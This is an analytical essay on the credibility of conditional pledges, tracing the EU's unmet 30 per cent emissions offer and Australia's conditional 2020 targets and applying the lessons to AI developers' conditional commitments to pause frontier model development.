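# Conditional climate pledges and the credibility of conditional AI pause commitments

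## What a conditional pledge is and what would make it bind

A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if a stated condition is met, while an unconditional pledge applies whatever others do. Governments have been making conditional pledges about greenhouse gas emissions for nearly two decades, and AI companies now make them about halting the development of more capable models.

The European Union's 2020 emissions pledge and Anthropic's statement about pausing AI development use similar wording. In March 2007 the leaders of the EU's member states endorsed a 30 per cent cut in emissions between 1990 and 2020, "provided that other developed countries commit themselves to comparable emission reductions" and that the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately (European Council, *Presidency Conclusions*, 2007). In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote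 in its essay *When AI builds itself* that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading AI companies verifiably did the same.

The two are not equally firm. EU leaders put an unconditional pledge underneath their offer, a "firm independent commitment" to cut at least 20 per cent, so the condition governed only the last ten points. Anthropic's sentence has no such floor. It also rests on a prior condition, that systems exist with which developers could check on one another, and "we expect that we would" is nearer to a forecast than to a promise. (Endorsing an objective is not quite a promise either.)

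### If others act, and if others help

Both sentences contain a reciprocity condition, which means the pledger will act if others take comparable action. Many climate pledges instead contain a support condition, which requires others to supply finance, technology or training. Devpolicy's *Conditions (and risks) attached* (2019) gives the example of Indonesia, which promised to bring its 2030 emissions 29 per cent below their expected path on its own, and up to 41 per cent with international support.

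A condition of support can be met in part, because support can arrive in instalments and a government that receives half the money can build half the wind farms. A reciprocity condition depends on what rivals do. The pledger fears paying for a cut, or giving up a lead, while others carry on, and it may need several of them to act before it will act at all.

AI pause pledges have reciprocity conditions, and no leading developer is asking for money in return for stopping. Most conditional targets under the 2015 Paris Agreement have support conditions, so the closer precedent is the older, smaller set of offers for 2020 that developed countries made around the 2009 Copenhagen conference. Even those offers differ from AI pledges, because a country that keeps emitting while others cut benefits from their cuts, whereas an AI developer that keeps training while others pause could, as Anthropic put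 it, "inherit the lead". A developer that pauses therefore has more to lose than a country that cuts emissions if it is wrong about whether the others have stopped.

### The pledges made at Copenhagen and Cancún

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992. Under its *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), developed countries were to submit emissions targets for 2020 by the end of January 2010, and developing countries were to list the actions they would take. Developed countries also set a goal of mobilising 100 billion dollars a year by 2020 to help developing ones. The form for the targets had columns for the size of the cut and the base year but none for conditions, so governments wrote those beside the number.

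In the UNFCCC's completed list, *Quantified economy-wide emissions targets for 2020*, nine of the sixteen entries are conditional on reciprocal action by other countries, including those of the EU, Australia, Japan, Norway and Russia. Only Belarus asked for technology and training. Canada's entry is unusual because its 17 per cent target was to be aligned with whatever target the United States enacted, and the US target itself depended on legislation that had not yet passed.

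The Accord provides for checking whether countries deliver their cuts and their finance, but it has no clause on who decides whether a condition has been met. At Cancún a year later, governments asked the treaty's secretariat for a technical paper to help them understand the "assumptions and conditions" of the targets and compare the effort behind them (quoted in UNFCCC 2012). The secretariat also listed the targets with their conditions in the *Compilation of economy-wide emission reduction targets* (UNFCCC 2011), and a later UNFCCC decision continued the work of "clarifying" the targets through 2012. These mandates gave nobody the power to rule on whether a condition had been met.

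### The Paris Agreement and its national plans

The Paris Agreement extended the practice of self-chosen targets to all its parties. Each must maintain a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate plan that it writes for itself, renews every five years and is supposed to make more ambitious each time. Under this sort of arrangement, which diplomats call pledge and review, each party sets its own target and reports on it but faces no penalty for missing it.

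By 9 November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, 129 of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties had submitted NDCs that depended at least partly on international support. Pauw, Castro and colleagues reviewed all 168 first-round plans in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*. Their 2019 Climate Policy summary, *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement*, reports that 136 of them had support conditions.

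These counts seem to contradict Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), who wrote in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)* that very few NDCs use conditionality at all. They probably meant reciprocity conditions, since they complain about large polluters free-riding on others' efforts. If so, both claims are right, and promises to act "if others do", which were common in the pledges for 2020, had become rare by the time of Paris.

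### What developers would stop doing in a pause

A frontier developer is a company building AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It makes a new model through a training run, a very large computation that can occupy a data centre for weeks or months. A pause is a temporary halt to training or deploying more capable models. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Anthropic offered to do either but did not specify which activities would stop.

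The gap matters more than it would have a few years ago. The essay is about AI systems doing AI research, and in May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. If a pause halted only large training runs, that research would continue, and a developer could end the pause with better methods than it had at the start. A pause pledge needs equivalents of the quantity, base year and deadline in an emissions target, and so far it mostly lacks them.

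Calls for an AI pause are older than conditional pledges to pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The letter "was not heeded", according to the institute's *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026). The institute was asking every developer to pause at the same time, whereas a conditional pledge is one developer's statement of what it would do if the others agreed.

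### Five questions

The worth of any such pledge, by a state or by a company, turns on the answers to five questions.

1. Is the condition clear enough for two readers to agree on whether it holds? Honest people can differ over "comparable" and "adequately" in the EU text. Australia did somewhat better with its highest offer, a 25 per cent cut if the world agreed on a deal capable of stabilising greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million or lower, because a climate scientist could at least estimate that. For support conditions the problem is widespread: Pauw and colleagues found that countries often did not define them well.

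2. Who judges? Where the text names nobody, the job falls to the pledger, who will have to pay if the answer is yes. When the European Commission looked into going beyond 20 per cent, the explanation carried by EUbusiness was that the conditions "have not yet been met". That may well have been correct. It was still the EU's own reading of the EU's own condition. The 2018 rulebook for the Paris Agreement did not fill the gap, since, as Devpolicy pointed out, it leaves conditionality unaddressed. Anthropic acknowledged the problem for AI, writing that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Its own pledge has no adjudicator.

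3. What follows once the condition holds? The trigger is the event or finding that turns a conditional pledge into an obligation to act. In a strong pledge the obligation begins at that point. In a weak one the trigger merely reopens the discussion, and the pledger's parliament or board must decide all over again, perhaps with different people in the room.

4. What does backing out cost? A court might enforce a law. Otherwise the main deterrent is what political scientists call audience costs, the price that leaders pay with their own public for going back on their word. A condition lowers that price, because a reluctant pledger can dispute that it holds and never has to admit to breaking a promise. The identity of the pledger matters too. Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022), in *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, drew on expert assessments of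 national pledges and found that the quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in credibility than anything else they examined. The costs and benefits of cutting emissions explained almost none of it. Credibility here means how far others have reason to expect the pledger to act if the condition holds.

5. Did conduct differ from what the unconditional pledge alone would have produced? Suppose a country promises 20 per cent, offers 30, and ends up at 25. A recession could have done that, or cheap gas. To credit the conditional offer, one needs some decision that officials took because of it. Japan's entry for 2020 makes the comparison harder still: all of its 25 per cent depended on an agreement among the major economies, so there was no unconditional figure to measure against.

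### Four ways a conditional pledge can end

The condition in a conditional pledge may never hold. If it does hold, the pledger may or may not act. The pledger may also withdraw the offer before anyone can test it.

A single "fulfilment rate" would hide the differences between these outcomes. In an invented set of ten pledges, the condition never holds for six, one pledger honours its promise, one fails to, and two withdraw early. The rate is 10 per cent if the divisor is all ten pledges, and 50 per cent if it is only the two that faced a test. Counting every unbroken pledge as fulfilled gives 90 per cent. All three calculations are correct, but the last treats the six untested pledges and the two withdrawn ones as successes.

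The six untested pledges are hard to assess. A promise of the form "if you do this, I will do that" is broken only if you do this and I don't do that. If you never act, I keep my word by doing nothing, but the promise hasn't changed emissions or training runs, and nobody has learned whether I meant it. A government or company that privately expects the condition to go unmet can therefore promise almost anything.

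When pledges are conditional on reciprocity, the pledges themselves can keep the condition from being met. If two countries each promise a cut of 20 per cent outright and 30 per cent if the other does 30, both keep their word whether they stop at 20 or go to 30, and neither pledge requires them to move from 20 to 30. Several of the offers for 2020 had roughly this structure, with Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein attaching conditions almost identical to the EU's. Similarly, two AI developers that had both published Anthropic's sentence could continue training indefinitely without contradicting it.

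Heitzig and colleagues designed a scheme to escape this trap, and it shows roughly what a binding version would require. Each country passes a law specifying in numbers how much it will cut and what the others must do in return. A formula then selects the largest set of cuts compatible with all the laws, and every country immediately owes its share, with no treaty or further vote. In their example, country A offers to match every two gigatonnes of carbon cut worldwide with at least one of its own, up to ten a year. Countries B, C and D each offer eight if the world total reaches thirty. The offers add up to 34, every condition holds, and all four countries are bound. The scheme's design settles the first three questions but does less to settle the fourth. The simulations assumed full compliance, and the designers accept that if the laws bind only weakly, countries would need monitoring and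 sanctions, as they would under any treaty.

An untriggered pledge might still do some good indirectly by persuading others to act, but the evidence for this is thin. Underdal and colleagues (2012), in *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, estimated that a cut by one major emitter lowers the cost of cutting for the others and so widens the range of possible deals, but apparently not by enough to change what they would do alone. Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, ran a laboratory game in which one leader and three followers paid into a common pot. A conditional promise by the leader could raise contributions if it was credible, or if carrying it out made a large difference to the followers, but only when the leader did not stand to gain disproportionately. If this result carries over to AI, a leading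 company's conditional pledge might not persuade others, since a coordinated pause could preserve its lead.

Public opinion is even less encouraging. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports a survey of more than 10,000 people in ten high-emitting countries. Respondents said how large a cut their own country should promise, were told of a foreign country's pledge, and then answered again. They raised their answer only when the foreign pledge was unconditional and larger than their first answer, and then only slightly. When the foreign pledge equalled their first answer, they wanted a smaller cut from their own country if the pledge's last ten points were conditional than if the whole pledge was unconditional. The foreign pledges were hypothetical, and governments bargaining over a real one may react differently from survey respondents.

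## The European Union's offer to cut emissions by 30 per cent

In March 2007 the European Union pledged to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 unconditionally, and by 30 per cent on conditions. It never moved to the 30 per cent target, yet by 2020 its emissions were about 31 per cent below their 1990 level.

### What the others had to do

The offer required other developed countries to make "comparable" cuts and the more advanced developing countries to contribute "adequately", but it did not specify how to measure either. It gave numbers only for the EU's own commitments.

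"Comparable" might mean the same percentage cut, the same cost as a share of national income, or the same emissions per head, and a country can meet one of these standards but not another. The comparison also depends on the base year. The United States offered at Copenhagen to cut emissions by 17 per cent from 2005 levels, which was only about 4 per cent below 1990 levels. "Adequately" is even vaguer, and nobody listed which developing countries counted as more advanced.

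In the paragraph just before the offer, the European Council, where the heads of government meet, called on developed countries to cut their emissions collectively by about 30 per cent by 2020. For developing countries, the European Commission, the EU's executive, was by 2010 citing a range of 15 to 30 per cent below their expected emissions in 2020. Neither figure became part of the condition, although the leaders had at least the first when they made the offer. When they restated the offer in December 2008, they replaced "adequately" with "commensurate" and tied the offer to an ambitious global agreement at Copenhagen, which made the condition no easier to check. They may have stayed vague for diplomatic reasons, since a numerical test for China or India would have looked like an outside demand before the bargaining had begun.

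### From an automatic cut to a report

The Commission first tried to make the offer carry itself out. Its main instrument was the EU's emissions trading system, in which power stations and factories must hold an allowance for every tonne they emit, and the EU limits the total number of allowances. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) contained an Article 28 under which that limit would tighten by formula, starting in the year after the EU concluded a climate agreement:

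reduction in the 2020 limit = extra EU cut that the agreement demands × the trading system's share of EU cuts

If the agreement had required another 500 million tonnes of cuts and the system's share had been 60 per cent, the 2020 limit would have dropped by 300 million allowances without a further vote. Companies could have covered up to half of that drop with credits for emission cuts abroad. The Commission wanted companies to be able to predict the rules.

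The automatic step lasted less than a year. As Kérébel recounts in *The Results of Negotiations on the "Climate and Energy Package"*, the European Parliament's environment committee endorsed it, but the final compromise of December 2008 replaced it with a new round of codecision, in which the Parliament and the member states' ministers must both approve a law.

By then the financial crisis had arrived, and member states were arguing over how to pay for the unconditional 20 per cent cut. Italy estimated that the package would cost it €18 billion a year, threatened to veto it and wanted to reopen it after Copenhagen. Poland also threatened a veto, mainly to protect its coal-fired power stations, and joined six other eastern members in asking the richer states to take on more of the burden. Ministers could not agree, so the heads of government took over the main decisions.

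A companion law covered transport, heating, farming and waste, which lie outside the trading system. Article 8 of that law, *Decision No 406/2009/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), usually called the Effort Sharing Decision, shows what remained of the 30 per cent:

1. The EU signs an international agreement leading to mandatory cuts of more than 20 per cent by 2020.
2. Within three months, the Commission reports on eight subjects. They include the comparability of other countries' commitments, the competitiveness of EU manufacturers and the effect on farming.
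3. "If appropriate", the Commission proposes an amendment to the law.
4. The Parliament and the ministers pass the amendment, change it or turn it down.

The final Article 28 of the Emissions Trading Directive followed the same course.

The political offer depended on what other countries committed themselves to do, but the law made the EU's own signature on a treaty the trigger, so voluntary pledges could not start the procedure, however generous they were. The treaty also had to contain mandatory cuts deeper than 20 per cent, so EU negotiators would have accepted a deeper target before the Commission began its report on whether to have one. Article 8 is in practice a plan for putting a treaty into effect. The Commission would judge whether other countries' commitments were comparable only after the EU had signed.

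Some members of the European Parliament were more optimistic about the 30 per cent target. In the Parliament's *Shared effort to reduce greenhouse gas emissions (debate)* (2008), Satu Hassi, who steered the decision through, listed the target's inclusion in the legal text among the Parliament's improvements, though she also complained that almost every prime minister had gone to the summit to weaken the package. The Danish liberal Johannes Lebech said the target was "written into the agreement". Jean-Louis Borloo, the French minister speaking for the member states, said more precisely that any greater commitment after Copenhagen would have to go through codecision. He meant to reassure members that the Parliament could block any weakening of the text, but the procedure would also let a large enough minority of governments block a greater commitment.

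The higher target immediately created one duty for member states, which was to report the extra measures they were planning in case an agreement was reached. The effect on their conduct was small, but it can be attributed to the conditional part of the pledge.

### The price in 2010

The Copenhagen conference ended in December 2009 without a binding treaty. Five months later, the European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) stated in half a sentence that the conditions for the 30 per cent offer were "clearly not met". The Commission acknowledged that countries responsible for some 80 per cent of world emissions had made pledges, but judged the pledges too weak to keep warming below 2°C. It did not assess whether any country's pledge was comparable to the EU's.

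The verdict was still defensible, because there was no treaty and the American offer fell far short of 30 per cent on a 1990 base. But the Commission also wrote that any decision to move to 30 per cent would have to take account of the economic consequences at home, a test that the offer of March 2007 does not contain. In practice, then, the EU would have gone to 30 per cent if others did enough and if the economic cost still looked acceptable at the time of the decision.

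The cost had fallen because the recession had made the original target easier to reach. The Commission's estimates for 2020 changed as follows.

| | 20% target, estimated in 2008 | 20% target, estimated in 2010 | 30% target, estimated in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in 2020 | at least €70 billion | €48 billion | €81 billion |
| Share of GDP | 0.45% | 0.32% | 0.54% |
| Carbon price per tonne | about €32 | €16 | about €30 |

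These figures are additional energy costs, including investment, not lost GDP. The Commission gave three reasons for the fall from €70 billion to €48 billion. It had lowered its economic growth assumption from 2.4 to 1.7 per cent a year, higher oil prices had encouraged people to save energy, and it expected companies to carry forward allowances left unused during the recession, which would keep the carbon price down.

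The 30 per cent target was now estimated to cost €11 billion more than the €70 billion governments had accepted for 20 per cent in 2008. Spending the original €70 billion would have taken them about two-thirds of the way from 20 to 30 per cent. The estimate also assumed that emissions inside the EU would fall by only 25 per cent, with leftover allowances and credits from abroad covering the rest.

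The Commission then tested the main worry behind the condition, that factories would lose business to countries with weaker rules. It modelled the EU cutting emissions by 30 per cent while other countries kept to the low end of their pledges. Energy-intensive industries such as metals and chemicals lost around 1 per cent more output than under the 20 per cent target. The worst-hit group, a residual category of chemicals, lost 3.5 per cent instead of 2.4. These results depended on the EU continuing to give such industries free allowances. Even so, they weaken the case for the condition, because the extra losses were small in the situation it was meant to prevent.

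There were real arguments against a 30 per cent cut. Companies had less money to invest, and banks were lending less. The poorer member states also had proportionally more potential for further cuts, so a cost that was modest for Europe as a whole could be large for Poland.

### Who wanted to move, and who refused

In July 2010 the British, French and German ministers responsible for climate policy, including Borloo for France, publicly argued that the European Union should cut emissions by 30 per cent without waiting for its condition to be met. Their case was largely about European industry and investment.

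Poland led the resistance. In June 2011 it alone blocked a joint statement by EU environment ministers on the Commission's low-carbon roadmap, which had found that a 25 per cent cut inside the EU by 2020 would be cost-effective. In March 2012 it alone blocked a second text, on milestones for the decades after 2020. Poland stopped the EU from endorsing steps towards the 30 per cent target, but it did not veto the target itself, as people often say, because the Commission never proposed it as law. Under codecision Poland would have needed allies to block a legislative amendment, and the events of 2008 suggest that it would have found some.

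The debate then shifted to energy prices and the economy. Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre (2013) report in *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?* that EU leaders declared in May 2013 that policy must ensure "competitive" energy prices, and that the director of the employers' federation BusinessEurope blamed the cost of climate policies for the flagging economy. No EU institution declared the condition met, and the offer expired at the end of the decade.

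### Where the 31 per cent came from

According to the European Commission, EU emissions were 7 per cent below their 1990 level in 2005, 10 per cent below in 2008 and about 14 per cent below in 2009. They were roughly 24 per cent below in 2019 and 31 per cent below in 2020. The last two figures, unlike the earlier ones, exclude the United Kingdom, which had left the EU, so a difference of a point or two between the earlier and later figures means little.

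The first seven percentage points of the reduction came before the offer, and a good part of them came from the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe during the 1990s. The Commission credited the next three to climate policy and high energy prices. The recession seems to explain most of the four points in 2009, since emissions in the trading system fell by 11.6 per cent that year, and the pandemic explains most of the seven in 2020. The remaining ten or so came between 2009 and 2019, when the economy mostly grew. Policy surely deserves much of the credit for these, especially support for renewable energy and efficiency rules, but slow growth and cheaper wind and solar power also helped, and these totals don't show how much each contributed.

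Without the pandemic, the EU would probably have cut emissions by around 25 per cent by 2020, well above its unconditional target but short of 30 per cent. The Commission had expected the 30 per cent target to produce almost exactly that cut inside the EU, so the EU would have roughly met the domestic part of the higher target without ever adopting it.

The EU could therefore probably have afforded the 30 per cent target. The pandemic year is not evidence of this, because shutting down an economy is a ruinously expensive way to cut emissions. The Commission's own estimate of the cost was already modest in 2010, when nobody could be sure how cheap solar panels would become. Adopting the target would still have made a difference. The Commission thought it would mean withholding some 1.4 billion allowances from auction between 2013 and 2020, and a carbon price nearer €30 than €16 would have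 given companies more reason to invest early. Some of those allowances would have gone unused anyway, so the failure to adopt the target added less than 1.4 billion tonnes of emissions.

It is harder to show that the condition held the cut back. Several governments had nearly blocked the package for 20 per cent, and they would hardly have agreed to an unconditional 30. Without the condition, the EU would most likely have offered only 20 per cent in 2007. The condition mattered more after 2010, when cost estimates had fallen and some large member states wanted a deeper cut. By then, it was easier for opponents to say that the conditions had not been met than to say that they could afford the cut but did not want it.

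### Whether the offer could have moved anyone

The argument for holding ten percentage points back is that they can be used in bargaining. Most of the benefit of any country's cuts goes to other countries, as Hovi and colleagues point out, so a government that commits to its full cut at the outset provides a public good and has nothing left to trade. Aklin and colleagues add some reasons why making such an offer in public might help. Interest groups abroad learn that a better deal is available, which gives them something to organise around. The leaders who made the offer may also find it embarrassing to retreat, and voters elsewhere are encouraged to compare their own government's effort with the EU's.

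The legal text can also be defended. The EU expected to settle the 30 per cent target in a treaty, which would have bound it internationally whatever Article 8 said about reports and proposals. Other governments did not need an automatic clause in EU law as long as they believed that EU negotiators would agree to 30 per cent in return for sufficient commitments from them. But nobody had told these governments what commitments would be sufficient.

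The estimates in *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* suggest that an EU cut alone would not have moved the United States, China, India or Japan, because it would have lowered their costs by too little. Underdal, Hovi, Kallbekken and Skodvin also examined how domestic politics affects what the EU and the United States are willing to contribute. Emissions trading between the powers would lower the total cost further, because cuts would be made where they are cheapest. But it would also shift wealth between countries, and domestic politics tends to give extra weight to powerful groups that stand to lose, such as Poland's coal industry within the EU.

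The offer was also unlikely to be big enough on its own to persuade the United States or China to remake its energy system. The extra cut, 10 per cent of the EU's 1990 emissions, was roughly 550 million tonnes a year, or about 1 per cent of world emissions in 2010. Hovi and colleagues argue that a reward for cooperating must be both credible and big enough to change the mind of a country that would rather let others do the work. The outcome at Copenhagen fits this argument, but it is weak evidence because it was only one conference and its failure had many other causes.

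EU politicians did not rely heavily on the conditional offer when they launched the policy. Before the March 2007 summit, the environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, called 30 per cent the benchmark for a worldwide agreement, but according to Agence Europe's *Spring summit may choose to make targets on renewables binding*, the example of a unilateral commitment would convince the United States. Angela Merkel, who chaired the summit, said afterwards that the deal would make the EU "really credible", and the deal's centrepiece, as RFE/RL reported in *EU: Summit Takes On Climate Change* (2007), was the unconditional 20 per cent cut.

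Aklin and colleagues conclude from their surveys that conditional pledges do more to win domestic support for climate policy than to bring about bigger deals between countries. When they asked people to choose between possible pledges for their own country, the public in most of the countries surveyed favoured a conditional cut only on top of an unconditional one that already met the average level needed to prevent dangerous warming. The EU set its condition lower, on cuts beyond 20 per cent, although Dimas had said it would take a 30 per cent cut to keep climate change from becoming too dangerous.

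## Australia's conditional targets and the other offers made for 2020

Australia, like the EU, promised a small cut outright and a larger one if certain conditions were met. But it attached numbers to its conditions, and it had an independent body to check them. In February 2014 that body reported that other countries had done enough for Australia to go beyond its unconditional target, but the government kept that target.

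### Conditions with numbers in them

Australia pledged to cut its emissions by 5 per cent between 2000 and 2020 whatever other countries did. It would cut them by up to 15 per cent under a global agreement in which major developing economies promised to "substantially restrain emissions" and advanced economies took on comparable commitments. It would cut them by 25 per cent only if the agreement would hold greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million (ppm).

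The EU also used the word "comparable", but the Australian government spelled out what it meant by the word in a list of conditions, which the Climate Change Authority's *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014) reprints. Three of the conditions included figures. The last column of the table below gives the estimates that the Authority, an independent body, later compared with those figures.

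| Test | For 15 per cent | For 25 per cent | Estimate in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at which greenhouse gases would stabilise | 510–540 ppm | 450 ppm or lower | about 550 ppm |
| Advanced economies' combined cut, 1990 to 2020 | 15–25% | at least 25% | 12–18% |
| Major developing economies' combined cut by 2020, against expected emissions | no figure | at least 20% | 13–16% |

Unlike the EU, Australia also listed the seven developing economies it meant, including China, India and Brazil. Some of its conditions were still vague. The 15 per cent target required "substantive" commitments from developing countries and "progress towards" including forests, but Australia did not specify how much of either would be enough.

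In written questions published in the UNFCCC's *A compilation of questions to Australia* (2015), China objected that Australia measured its own cuts from 2000 but expected other rich countries to measure theirs from 1990. China calculated that, counting land use, Australian cuts of 15 and 25 per cent from 2000 equalled cuts of 9.7 and 20 per cent from 1990. Australia was therefore asking the others to cut by at least 15 per cent in return for a cut of about 10 per cent. The Climate Change Authority, however, estimated that a 25 per cent cut by Australia would have been the deepest of any country it compared, measured against the emissions each country could expect without new policies.

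The policy also allowed for a smaller increase, to "up to 15 per cent". Before any move above 5 per cent, the government wanted to know what other countries had promised, to have grounds for believing them, and to have clear rules for counting emissions and trading carbon credits. None of these conditions concerned the size of any country's cuts. The government said it "will not increase" its target above 5 per cent "until" they were met, but it did not commit to an increase afterwards. "Up to 15 per cent" also has no minimum, so on a strict reading only the top level committed Australia to a definite larger number.

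### What the Climate Change Authority found

The Authority was a statutory agency chaired by Bernie Fraser, and its nine members had expertise ranging from climate science to business. It could recommend a target but not set one. The Clean Energy Act of 2011 required it to recommend national emissions goals after considering many matters, including Australia's international undertakings, other countries' efforts, the world's remaining emissions budget, and the economic and social effects in Australia. The Authority described the government's published conditions as "only one input".

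It nevertheless took the conditions seriously. It split each one into clauses, put the evidence next to each clause and gave a verdict.

All three clauses of the condition for going beyond 5 per cent had been met. By then 99 countries, with more than 80 per cent of world emissions, had registered goals for 2020. The United States, China and India had agreed to report on their progress under common rules, and the Kyoto Protocol, the UN treaty that set emissions targets for developed countries, had settled how Australia would count its own emissions. Four industry groups, including the Business Council of Australia, disagreed, arguing mainly that developing countries had not yet promised substantial restraint and that rich countries' commitments did not match Australia's. The Authority disputed these claims and added that they were relevant to the conditions for 15 per cent, not to those for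 going beyond 5 per cent.

The 15 per cent target had four tests. The Authority thought that the tests on developing countries' commitments and on forests and carbon markets were met, and that the two numerical tests were partly met. Rich countries' estimated cut of 12 to 18 per cent straddled the bottom of the required range. The ppm test was harder to assess because the level at which greenhouse gases stabilise depends heavily on emissions after 2020, which nobody could observe in 2014. Most studies pointed to about 550 ppm, but the Authority could not rule out 540. It wrote that "different readers legitimately might come to different conclusions". Using figures avoided a dispute about what "comparable" means, but still left room for disagreement about forecasts.

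The Authority read the conditions generously on one point. People often told it that the conditions required a legally binding treaty, but it replied that the lower step did not mention an agreement's legal form and that a set of UN decisions might be enough for the higher levels. EU law, by contrast, had made the EU's conditional offer depend on a treaty.

The Authority found that the 25 per cent level had failed its five tests, marking one as partly met and the other four as not met or not yet met. It thought the rich countries' targets were unlikely to add up to a 25 per cent cut even on the most favourable assumptions. Several of those targets also had conditional upper levels, so Australia's condition would probably have failed even if every government had moved to its top offer at the same time.

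### The recommendation and its price

The Authority recommended a cut of at least 15 per cent, plus another 4 percentage points from "carryover", for an effective target of 19 per cent. Carryover was Australia's surplus from the previous round of Kyoto targets. Australia had been allowed to emit an average of 108 per cent of its 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. It averaged 104 per cent, which left it with 116 million tonnes of unused emissions rights.

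The Climate Change Authority gave three reasons for raising the target from 5 to 19 per cent: a 5 per cent cut would leave later generations an improbably large task, other countries were moving faster, and the cost was manageable. None of these was that the conditions for 15 per cent had been met. The increase came to 427 million tonnes over the period to 2020, which Australia could buy abroad for between 200 and 900 million dollars. The Authority estimated the effect on annual growth in income per person at 0.02 per cent, though it had to model the existing carbon-pricing law, which the government was about to repeal.

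The second reason is the hardest to assess, even with good data. Australia would have needed to cut emissions to 10 per cent below their 2000 level to match the 17 per cent cut from 2005 that the United States had promised, but 20 per cent below to match the change since 2000 that the same American target implied. The Authority used four measures and found that the 5 per cent target was at the weaker end on most of them.

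The Authority's recommendation was reasonable as policy advice but less useful as a ruling on whether Australia's conditions had been met, because the Authority found the conditions for 15 per cent unclear and then recommended 15 per cent on other grounds. A government that wanted to refuse the 15 per cent target could treat the whole report as an opinion about what Australia ought to do.

### Why the government stayed at 5 per cent

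The government had decided to keep the 5 per cent target before the final report arrived. A conservative coalition under Tony Abbott had taken office in September 2013 after promising to repeal the carbon price, and it also introduced legislation to abolish the Authority, as AFP's *Climate body says Australia emissions target 'not credible'* (2014) noted. The Authority's draft, published in October, had already called 5 per cent inadequate. According to Eco-Business' *Hunt sticks with emissions target*, the environment minister, Greg Hunt, answered that the government would consider future targets in 2015 and had "no plans to purchase international permits", which ruled out the cheapest way of exceeding 5 per cent.

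In November, during UN talks in Warsaw, Abbott said that Australia had made "one commitment and one commitment only", to cut emissions by 5 per cent. SBS's *Only target to cut CO2 is 5%: Abbott* noted that his coalition had supported the range up to 25 per cent since 2009 and reaffirmed it in its 2010 climate plan. Abbott explained that Australia would not make further binding commitments without similar action from other countries, and he saw "no evidence of that". Hunt maintained that the policy had always been a 5 per cent cut and a review in 2015.

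Abbott's argument is a reasonable reply on the 15 per cent level, since the Authority was unsure whether the rich countries had done enough. But it doesn't answer the finding on the lower step, which required only clear and credible promises, not similar action. Hunt's date was also awkward, because Australia had undertaken under the Kyoto Protocol to say by 30 April 2014 whether it would raise its target. When the final report came out, the government said it would not change the target, according to International Business Times' *Australia Not Committing To 15% Carbon Emission Reduction Target Despite CCA Review*. In May, the Australian Government's *Submission to the Ad-Hoc Working Group on the Durban Platform* (2014) described the government as "firmly committed" to 5 per cent.

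Labor had not been eager to raise the target either, so the change of government was not solely to blame. In 2012, Labor set Australia's Kyoto target at the 5 per cent level and kept the higher levels as a later option (UNFCCC, 2012). In April 2013, with Labor still in office, the Australian Government (2013) argued that the review due in 2014 "will not be meaningful" if only countries with Kyoto targets took part, because they accounted for less than 14 per cent of world emissions. Labor might have accepted the Authority's verdict, but it could also have used this argument to reject it.

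The refusal had few measurable consequences for the government. Erwin Jackson of the Climate Institute, an Australian research group, said Abbott's statement damaged the country's credibility. Third World Network reported that developing countries complained at the June 2014 talks in Bonn about the conditions rich countries attached to doing more. The Authority survived and found in a later report that new evidence supported its verdict on the lower step. When a television interviewer asked Hunt whether the government would listen to the Authority's advice on targets after 2020, he described it as one of "a variety of different sources of information" (transcript on Hunt's website). The government did not withdraw the higher targets either. Campaigners who watched a UN session on Australia's progress in June 2015, quoted by the citizen-journalism site No Fibs, reported that Australia's delegates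 said those targets were still on the table but were not the focus of the current review.

The Authority had wanted to use the carried-over surplus for a deeper cut, but in answers collected in UNFCCC's *Session SBI45 (2016)*, the government said it planned to count the units towards the unconditional target. It was then projecting emissions of 593 million tonnes for 2020, about 6 per cent more than in 2000. However, it judged itself against a total for the whole period from 2013 to 2020, which the surplus made easier to meet.

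A law that raised the target automatically on the Authority's finding would have made the increase harder to refuse, since ministers would have had to ask parliament to undo it. Parliament might well have agreed, given that it repealed the carbon price law in 2014.

### New Zealand, Japan, Norway and Canada

New Zealand's first offer was entirely conditional. It would cut emissions to 10 to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020 if a global agreement put the world on a path to no more than 2°C of warming, with developed countries making comparable efforts and the larger developing countries acting in line with their capabilities. It also wanted workable rules on land use and forestry and full access to an international carbon market. In 2013 it adopted an unconditional target of 5 per cent, half the low end of its conditional range. The UNFCCC's *Compilation of economy-wide emission reduction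 targets to be implemented by Parties* (2014) lists the old offer alongside the new target, but with the government now "ready to consider" further targets if its conditions were met. The change was partly a retreat, but it gave other countries a 5 per cent cut they could count on, whereas New Zealand had previously promised them nothing without a global agreement.

Japan's offer of 25 per cent also lacked a floor. In 2013, mostly for domestic reasons, Japan replaced it with a cut of 3.8 per cent from 2005 levels, which allowed emissions slightly above their 1990 level. Japan had relied more on coal for its electricity since the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, and the new target assumed no nuclear power because the government had not decided how much to use. Japan broke no promise, because the major economies had not reached the agreement it had asked for, but it withdrew the offer before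 anyone could test it. The UNFCCC's 2014 list mentions the old 25 per cent only in a footnote, without the condition.

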